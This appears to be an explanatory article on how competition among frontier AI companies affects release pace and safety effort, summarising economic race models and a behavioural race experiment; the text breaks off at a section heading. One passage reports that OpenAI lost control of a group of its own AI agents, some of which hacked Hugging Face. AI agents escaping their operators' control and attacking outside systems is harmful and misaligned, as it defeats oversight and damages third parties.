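# Competition among AI companies, the pace of release, and changing companies from within

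## The companies, the three questions and the terms

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. These companies compete for customers, investment, skilled researchers and the favour of their governments. Many critics have said that the companies are developing AI faster than they can make it safe, and since September 2026 several of the chief executives have said so too. It is harder to establish whether competition is the cause and what anyone could do about it.

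### The companies and their money

OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described it as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said that its donors, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had committed $1 billion in total. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors for larger-scale research. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares at that point and appoints all the corporation's directors. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) claimed that this arrangement provided the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry today", though he was assessing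 a board that he chairs.

OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they worried OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic launched its model Claude a few months later, and the two companies have competed closely ever since. Google reacted to ChatGPT by declaring an internal "code red". In December 2025, the newsletter *AI Roundup 147* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had declared a code red too and moved staff onto ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 on key benchmarks.

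Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) called it the first frontier AI company to go public, a label that leaves out Google and Meta, which listed long ago, and xAI's owner SpaceX, which listed in June. Anthropic and its founders raised over $107 billion from the public offering and a simultaneous private share sale, in which Google and Microsoft both bought shares. According to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026), both companies also sell Claude to their cloud customers. Google is therefore a part-owner of Anthropic and a sales channel for it, as well as a direct rival.

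Claude is Anthropic's main source of income. The company sells it through its own platform, applications such as the programming assistant Claude Code, and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its prospectus lists payment commitments of about $901 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic can hardly meet these commitments without fast sales growth. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, describes an independent trust that elects a majority of the board, while the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

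OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT subscriptions, business customers and, since 2026, advertising. It raised $122 billion in March 2026. Amazon promised $50 billion in that round, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reported that $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Such a condition would give OpenAI a reason to hurry even if it had no rivals. By November, investors were putting in more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion OpenAI had first sought, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

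The other companies get their money from different sources. Google and Meta pay for their models largely out of their much older advertising businesses, and founders at both companies hold shares with extra votes. Musk's xAI raised $20 billion from outside investors, including $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain, and then merged with SpaceX. Nairametrics reported that DeepSeek, which long relied on its founder's hedge fund, was close to a $12 billion funding round in October 2026.

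### Research, internal use and two kinds of release

People who discuss the "pace" of AI usually mix up four things. The speed of research is how quickly a company makes its models more capable. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, released or not, including to build the next one. A restricted release makes a model available to a chosen group of customers or testers, and a general release makes it available to anyone who signs up or pays. For example, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explained that only users Anthropic had approved could try the first Claude. Claude 2, by contrast, was open to the public from July 2023.

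Competition probably affects each of these differently. Customers can choose only between models they can use, so a rival's launch puts the most pressure on general release. A restricted release lets a company earn some money and show what it can do while giving fewer people the chance to misuse the model. Investors and prospective staff also care about research speed, and rivalry can drive it even when no product is close to release. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, OpenAI's researchers had tried the problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it.

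Internal deployment is the hardest of the four to observe, and customers will not leave a company over something they cannot see. Yet the competitive pressure may be severe, because a model that helps to build its successor speeds up every later step. The limit of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build the next generation with no human involvement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the commentator thezvi concluded that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

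Events at Anthropic in November 2026 show that the four can proceed at different speeds. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) for its next model in January instead of November, so that it could improve security and alignment, meaning the fit between a model's behaviour and human intentions. General releases of new frontier models were also on hold. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan and hostile account of Amodei's essay, adds that Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Smaller-scale research continued throughout, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted, though an outsider who counted only product launches would have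 missed it. Amodei has proposed a federal law with separate risk assessments before training, before internal use and before commercial release.

### The three questions

Does competition make companies release sooner and reduce their safety effort? Safety effort means the staff, computing power and testing time that a company devotes to preventing harm from its models, and the sales it gives up to do so. Competition could have one of these effects without the other. A company might bring a launch forward and still test as thoroughly by assigning more people to testing, or it might keep its release dates but move computing power from safety work to training.

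Can people inside the companies change this? Inside influence is anything staff, managers and directors do to change their company's conduct, such as arguing, refusing work, voting on the board or writing a safety framework. A safety framework is a company's written policy on the safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. People with very similar fears have drawn opposite conclusions about inside influence. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned because he thought his employer and its competitors were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. In the same week his colleague Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at the company, wrote publicly that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years.

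Would another way of developing AI be better? Governments, nonprofits or an international body could build frontier models, or the law could bind the companies more tightly. OpenAI's history is some evidence here, since it began as an alternative to commercial development and opened a commercial arm within four years. Showing that competition works badly would not answer the question, because a state project or a single protected company would have faults of its own.

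### Why companies might race

Two ideas from economics explain most of the worry. The first is the externality, a harm to people who had no part in a deal. For example, a bar that plays loud music until two in the morning makes money while its neighbours lose sleep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, where the developer doesn't pay for the harm to the victim. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

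A first-mover advantage is a gain that a company gets by arriving early and would not get by arriving later with an equally good product. The first café beside a new railway station gets commuters into the habit of buying there, and a second café with the same coffee has to win them away. For a frontier developer, the commuters are business customers who build their software around one company's model.

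Keeping these apart helps because they call for different remedies. A company with no rivals would still keep its profits and leave part of the harm to the public. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model, splits the motive to race into discounting (the preference for gains now over gains later), the hazard a company imposes on others, and the contest itself.

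An externality combined with a first-mover advantage makes a race to the bottom possible, in which rivals each cut safety effort because the others do, until all of them have less than they would jointly choose. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes the reasoning that could drive such a race: each firm may conclude that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued this way when the company loosened its safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that he said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors carried on. His remark is good evidence that executives think about rivals when they set safety policy. It is weaker evidence that a race to the bottom is under way, partly because he was defending an unpopular decision and partly because it does not show that the companies put less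 effort into safety than they would jointly choose.

The opposite hope is a race to the top, in which staff, customers or the press reward one company's good practice and its rivals copy it. A possible example came in September 2026. Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He and Altman then both pledged to give outside safety evaluators early access to their systems. Amodei has since asked Congress to require embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access like an employee's.

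The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Whether Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI is a question about counterfactual effect. OpenAI might have let evaluators in regardless, because two months earlier it had lost control of a large group of its own AI agents, some of which hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The same question applies to Anthropic's existence. Its founders created a company that says more about safety than most, but they also gave OpenAI its closest competitor, and nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have moved without them.

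### The missing comparison

The effect of competition on AI companies is hard to measure because there is no industry with the same technology but no rivalry to compare them with. Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT helps only a little, since the models, the money and the public attention all changed along with the rivalry.

Faster research makes it harder to tell whether competition is causing companies to rush their releases. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. If models improve twice as fast, new ones will probably reach customers more often even when competition is weak, so shorter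 gaps between launches do not prove that anyone is rushing. But subtracting the effect of faster research could understate the effect of competition, because companies may be speeding up their research to beat each other.

The companies also hold most of the evidence and decide what to show. METR saw Anthropic's data because Anthropic invited it in. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, but the Hindustan Times article noted that many details took more than a month to become public. Companies' statements about their intentions are no more reliable. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would not pace development unless the whole industry did. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the delay in pretraining, which no rival had matched. Companies use a prospectus to sell shares and limit lawsuits, and a chief executive's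 essay has readers in Congress. Some sceptics told the Hindustan Times' reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons, unrelated to safety, for putting off their listings. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive was decisive.

AI companies also face pressure to be cautious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, includes the prediction that market forces will push firms to release models even when they know that serious harm is likely. It also includes the reply that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because they fear the public and regulatory backlash. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome, so anyone who blames competition for a particular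 lapse has to show its effect in that setting.

Economic models and laboratory experiments can partly substitute for observing an AI industry without rivals. Researchers can remove the rivals from a model and recalculate, but the result depends on assumptions about risk and reward that nobody has measured well. They can also put people into an artificial race in a laboratory and observe their behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) does this with a two-player game. It also reviews earlier behavioural studies, in which competitive pressure could lead people to take more risks, though the effect varied with the context. Players in such games have no shareholders, safety staff or reputation to lose, so they may behave differently from companies.

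## What economic models say about racing and safety

An economic model of a race starts from assumptions about what each firm wants and can do, and derives what the firms would choose if each pursued its own interests. In most of the models below, the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own choice. Every firm can still be worse off in equilibrium than under a binding agreement, and the gap between the two outcomes measures the harm from rivalry. All but one of these models date from the twelve months to November 2026.

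### Safety as the price of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. It was published again in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

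A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity can represent the share of the value of success that it would lose if a competitor succeeded first.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, so overtaking is worth about s − d to it. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the runner-up can expect s(1 − e). It therefore overtakes when

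s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. They suggest that real teams might reach this level gradually, as each team trims its precautions a little in response to the other. The trimming stops at d/e because the runner-up no longer gains from another cut.

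With a lead of d = 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the chance of a disaster is 75%. The runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.05 to overtake. Its expected payoff from holding back is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety doubles to 0.5, and at an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution. Doubling the lead to 0.4 with enmity still at 0.8 would also raise safety to 0.5.

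In this model, the leader takes fewer precautions because of a rival that goes on to lose. A close competitor can therefore make an industry more dangerous even if it never builds the most powerful system.

Surprisingly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Such a team can't tell whether the race is close, so it can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more the outcome depends on capability rather than risk-taking. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is zero if the teams know nobody's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. In other cases, public knowledge is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With enmity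 and µ both at 0.5, for example, the risk is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

These percentages describe an artificial contest in which the teams choose once, cannot react to one another, and stop competing when one of them wins. Nobody has measured d or e for an AI company, and it isn't obvious how to.

### More firms, same resources

Adding teams usually makes the same contest more dangerous. With full enmity, µ = 2 and public capabilities, going from two teams to four raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 61%, because the best two of four teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams drawn alone. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ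 = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms as having scarce resources to divide between speed and safety, rather than fixed capabilities. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

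In one economic model, a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms. A firm that holds the whole pool gains from speed only by reaching AGI sooner. If two firms hold half each, both have a further reason to hurry, because working faster can let one reach AGI before the other. Each firm therefore moves resources out of safety to work faster. The industry speeds up with no more resources than before, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

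When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reported Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a firm expects to lose 30 from its rivals' race if it stays out, and its own entry would barely change the danger. Entering gives it a one in five chance of a prize worth 50, which improves its expected result from −30 to −20, so it enters even though it would prefer that nobody raced. The same reasoning could explain why executives ask for regulation while they spend billions on development, since a rule that binds everyone would free each company from the pressure to keep up.

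*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a method that values the right to wait before investing. In what it calls the "suicide region", firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. They do so because the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, and their fear of a rival gaining it outweighs even a risk to everyone's survival. The paper argues that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment, because a firm that cannot estimate how badly things might go cannot safely ignore the damages it might owe.

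In the budget model, limiting firms' resources doesn't reliably reduce risk. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reported that when there are few firms, extra resources may make them safer, because they can spend some of the money on precautions. A cap on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous. Consolidation, credible commitments and a cautious public project improve welfare in some versions of the model.

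The case for having fewer firms depends heavily on the assumption that firms draw on a fixed pool of resources. That assumption fits inputs in short supply, such as advanced chips. It fits money less well, since a new competitor brings its own investors, as xAI did. The new firm could add to the industry's total spending on both speed and safety, and the result would depend on how it divided its money between them.

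### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

In the models above, a firm gives up safety to work faster. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, instead studied when firms release their systems. In their model, two firms each have an AI system that may be unsafe, and each can release it in the first period or wait until the second. Release reveals whether the system is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one before the second period. If a firm waits, it tests its system privately. The tests can miss a fault but never raise a false alarm.

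Even a firm without rivals must choose between releasing a system early and waiting to test it. Suppose a safe system earns 1 in each period, an unsafe one costs the firm 5 in liability, and the chance of being unsafe is 20%. (All numbers here are illustrative, but the calculations follow the model's rules.) If the firm releases early, it loses an average of 0.2 in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5). But it learns whether the system is safe and keeps it on the market only if it is, which adds an average of 0.8 in the second period, for a total of 0.6. If the firm waits and its tests catch 90% of unsafe systems, it can expect 0.7, so waiting is better. If the tests catch only half of them, waiting is worth 0.3 and the firm releases early. Poor testing can therefore lead to early release even without competition.

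If there is a rival and the tests are perfect, nobody learns anything useful from an early release, and the two firms together would lose 0.2 by it. But a firm may have a reason to release first if doing so lets it keep 80% of the second-period market when its rival arrives, instead of the usual half. This head start matters only if both systems are safe, because if the rival's system is unsafe, the firm has the market to itself anyway. The gain from going first is therefore 0.3 of the market multiplied by the probability that both systems are safe.

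If the two systems have nothing in common, that probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the gain is 0.192, slightly less than the 0.2 a firm loses by releasing early. Each firm therefore waits as long as it expects the other to wait. If the systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, the probability rises to 0.8 and the gain to 0.24, so each firm releases early whatever its rival does. Similar technology therefore makes a race to the bottom more likely. Frontier models have a good deal in common, and Choi and colleagues point out that developers increasingly build AI systems with the same methods and from a small set of underlying models.

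Expectations can produce the same result with unrelated systems. If a firm believes its rival is about to release, it can expect to share the first-period market and the liability that goes with it. Its early loss falls to 0.1, while the head start it would concede by waiting is still worth 0.192. It therefore releases too, although both firms would have waited if each had trusted the other to do so. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

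Competition can also delay entry. When systems are alike, a firm can learn whether its own is safe by watching a rival's release. If the systems are still identical, but the first mover holds only 55% of the later market and private tests catch 85% of unsafe systems, each firm can expect a payoff of 0.3 when both release early. A firm that lets its rival go first can expect 0.36, because it enters only if the rival's system proved safe. Going first alone yields 0.24, less than the roughly 0.26 that each gets if both wait. Neither firm goes first, although each could expect more if both released early.

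Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, in the sense that more entry would raise the firms' joint profit. The public might still benefit from the delay. They find that when an accident would greatly harm society, it is usually best if no firm releases in the first period. They also find that firms release too early when the risk of a system being unsafe is fairly low, and wait for each other when it is higher. When the risk is very high, no firm releases, with or without competition.

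How much a head start is worth remains an open question. Choi and colleagues mention advantages from user data, from programmers using their company's own AI model, and from customers' difficulty in switching. They also cite research showing that the data advantage can be weak when rivals have access to similar data or when extra data soon stops helping. An equally important assumption is that firms can withdraw an unsafe system and stop the damage. A company can't do this if it has published its AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

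Holding firms liable solves only part of the problem. Choi and colleagues calculate that a single firm should pay the same share of the harm to society as it receives of the total benefit. If the firm earns 1 in profit for every 3 that consumers gain, it should pay a quarter of the harm, or 5 for an accident that does 20 in harm to society. Charging it the full 20 would make it too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Two firms that each face the right liability can still release too early in order to beat each other.

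A rule that forces firms to wait might not help either. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) examines a compulsory pause between announcing a finished model and releasing it. Suppose competing firms would release after 12 months, and the law adds a three-month wait during which they may not change the model. They would announce after nine months and still release at 12, so the public would get a less finished model on the same date. This result depends on the freeze in development. If firms could fix faults found by a review, waiting would be less wasteful. A minimum quality standard does much better in Qi's analysis. Qi describes the paper as preliminary, and it has not been peer reviewed.

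### When rivals can keep to a slower pace

In the models described so far, firms make one or two decisions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Andrew Koh of Columbia University model two firms that can change speed at any moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full racing. A safety threshold, which represents what researchers and institutions can handle, rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as that firm gets further above the threshold.

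A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The first effect is stronger, so both earn more if they advance together. Suppose two equally capable firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race, and the safety threshold rises at half their top speed. If they advance only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by 10% a year. Racing adds ten percentage points of growth but brings a yearly chance of losing everything. If that chance exceeds 10% and is the same at every distance above the threshold, the firms are jointly better off at the slower pace.

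Two firms that would both prefer to go slower together may still race, because a firm that breaks away also takes profit from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh worked out when firms can sustain a slower pace despite this temptation, focusing on strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't restrain themselves permanently. If it is high, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium and racing isn't. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms' top speed.

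Firms in this model can pace themselves without a contract. A firm that is behind always races to catch up. The firm that is ahead advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. When the two firms are level, they both pause if they are not too far above the threshold and race if they are far above it. The prospect of a joint race later can give them a reason to hold back now.

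The conclusion that a large enough danger stops a race contradicts the "suicide region", where firms rush ahead even when everyone's survival is at stake. Much of the disagreement seems to come from what a firm loses by waiting in each model. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning while they pause, so each has profits to protect and can expect its rival to want to avoid a disaster too. In the budget model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that stays out gives up its chance of the prize and is still exposed to everyone else's recklessness. An AI company with steady income from its existing models is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms. A company that needs rapid growth to meet its payment commitments, as Anthropic does, has less to gain from a long wait.

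Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version of their model in which rivals see a firm's new capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. Companies that want to pace their development would therefore need to know what the others are running internally. This version may understate the difficulty, because it assumes that hidden capabilities create no danger until deployment, while a real AI model used internally can do damage before any customer sees it.

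Armstrong and colleagues found that information adds to the danger. In their model each team chooses only once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut safety. When firms can respond to each other over time, the finding reverses, because the same knowledge lets them notice a broken promise and respond to it. AI companies release new models several times a year, which makes the model with repeated choices more realistic. The one-choice model would better fit the thinking of a company that believed a single breakthrough would settle the competition for good.

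### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to quantify the motives. Gan disclosed using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI outperforms human experts in every field. Three firms each divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Safety research gets 5% throughout. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means spending more time with half-understood systems. In Gan's main case, the first effect is larger.

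Each firm compares the danger that one more month of delay would remove with a hurdle, the least reduction in danger for which it would accept the delay. The hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of firms, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a firm's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% and π at 0.5. With κ at 0.075, a firm that is a year ahead has 2.5 times its rival's odds of winning. It would beat two level rivals 55% of the time, compared with one third if all three were level.

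The hurdle of about 8.3% a month has three parts. Impatience accounts for 0.25%, which is all that an industry acting as one would require. The hazard externality adds 0.50%, because each firm counts only a third of the danger its speed creates and so needs a reduction three times as large to persuade it. The contest adds the remaining 7.5%. Firms therefore keep going long after a common rule would have stopped them.

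| Gan's scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three firms, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two firms racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
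| Four or five firms racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In this scenario, a common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that reduction depends on whether it is removed first or second. Removing it first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. If firms first have to count all the danger that their own research creates, the risk falls from 75% to 33% while they are still competing, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total. The average over the two orders is about 65%, or 44% if full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A firm that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every private benefit of speed, and the prize is the largest of those benefits.

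The starting figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing firms spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes firms race at exactly that speed. As Gan acknowledges, this makes the contest large partly by construction, because it accounts for whatever impatience and the externality can't. When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed. The hurdle formula and the warning about the order of removal are more useful than the percentages.

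In Gan's model, if a rule makes every firm spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. The firms respond to the safer conditions by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the benefit. Audits that don't limit speed have the same weakness, so the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model. If all firms published their capability findings at once, no firm could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Real companies, however, publish late and keep much of their work private. Foreign competitors, which the model leaves out, would also read the findings.

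Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues disagree with Gan about how rivals respond when one firm holds back. According to UChicago Harris's account of their work, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving firm keeps anyway. With three firms, the turning point is a prize three times that amount. Gan's main case is exactly at that point, so rivals ignore a small act of restraint but slow down part of the way in response to a larger one.

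The two models also differ in their assumptions about computing power. Gan gives every new firm its own, so the total grows, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among the firms. Risk rises with the number of firms in both models, which makes the finding somewhat more robust, though it still depends on how much danger each additional firm adds. When Gan assumes that each new firm adds its own full amount of danger, firms may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, up to five firms.

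### Which assumptions drive which results

| Model | What firms choose | Main result | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A safety level, once | Close rivals and more information make the winner less safe | The first AI ends the race, and nobody can respond afterwards |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Splitting the industry among more firms adds speed and risk | The firms share a fixed pool of resources |
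| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | When to invest and deploy | Firms race although they expect to lose by it | The winner gains a decisive advantage |
| Choi and colleagues | Release now or later | Firms release too early, or wait for a rival to go first | A head start brings lasting market share, and a release reveals whether similar systems are safe |
| Qi | A release date | A compulsory wait lowers quality | Firms can't improve a model during the wait |
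| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Speed, at every moment | A high hazard sustains a slower pace, and secrecy undermines it | Firms can see and answer each other's moves, and they earn while they pause |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | A constant share of computing power for capability research | The contest and the externality together produce very fast development | The contest is strong enough to explain a speed that Gan assumed |

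Models of this kind can show that a race to the bottom follows from certain conditions, but not that AI companies are in one. To find out whether those conditions hold, researchers still need to measure quantities such as the value of a head start, how similar different companies' faults are, and how much danger a month of delay would remove.

Most of these models also treat safety purely as a cost to the firm, but customers pay for reliable systems, and work that makes an AI system follow instructions better can make it both safer and easier to sell. To the extent that this is true, competition would push companies towards some kinds of safety, but would do little to make them prevent harm to third parties.

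The models treat each firm as a single decision-maker with a fixed aim, usually profit. They include no researchers who could resign or directors who could outvote the founders, so they can't show whether people inside a company could change its course. They do identify what such people would have to change. Persuading a company to spend more on safety would help less than it seems if its researchers then used the extra safety margin to go faster. Persuading it to slow down would help most if its rivals slowed down too, and the models differ on whether they would.

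## Experiments and simulation games about AI races

An experiment can show whether people behave as the economic models predict when they face similar incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid members of the public to play a game about a race between two companies. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI.

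### How the race worked

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each player represented a company racing a randomly matched rival for "technological supremacy", though the instructions didn't mention AI.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each choice also earned experimental currency, with 100 units worth £2:

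| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe always paid 1.4 units more, which is less than 3 pence. Most of the money was in a prize of 100 units, which went to whoever was ahead at the end or was shared if players tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and, from the fifth on, had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

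A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no setback and kept the payments from each round.

Suppose you are in the 60% group and five rounds have passed. You have chosen Unsafe twice and your rival three times, so you have taken 6 steps and your rival 6.5. You can see both companies' positions, earnings, risks and last choices, and you have two minutes to decide. If you choose Safe, you will have 7 steps and your rival at least 7.5, so you will lose if the race ends after this round. If you choose Unsafe and your rival chooses Safe, you will both have 7.5 steps and would share the prize if the race ended then. But you would have chosen Unsafe in three of six rounds, which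 gives you a 30% chance of losing everything. If you both choose Unsafe, you will still be half a step behind.

The experiment compared three explanations for what people do in this position. If people respond to the level of risk, they should choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk is higher. If they follow their taste for risk, those who like to gamble should choose Unsafe more often. If they respond to the state of the race, the same person should choose differently when ahead and when behind. To measure taste for risk, Fernández Domingos and Han first had each player pick one of six coin flips, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to a gamble on either 2 or 70.

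The game also contains the dilemma behind a race to the bottom. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, whatever the maximum risk. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. At the two higher levels, both would do better if both chose Safe. But a player in the 60% group who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe can expect only 5.4 units, compared with about 27 for always choosing Unsafe too.

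### What the players responded to

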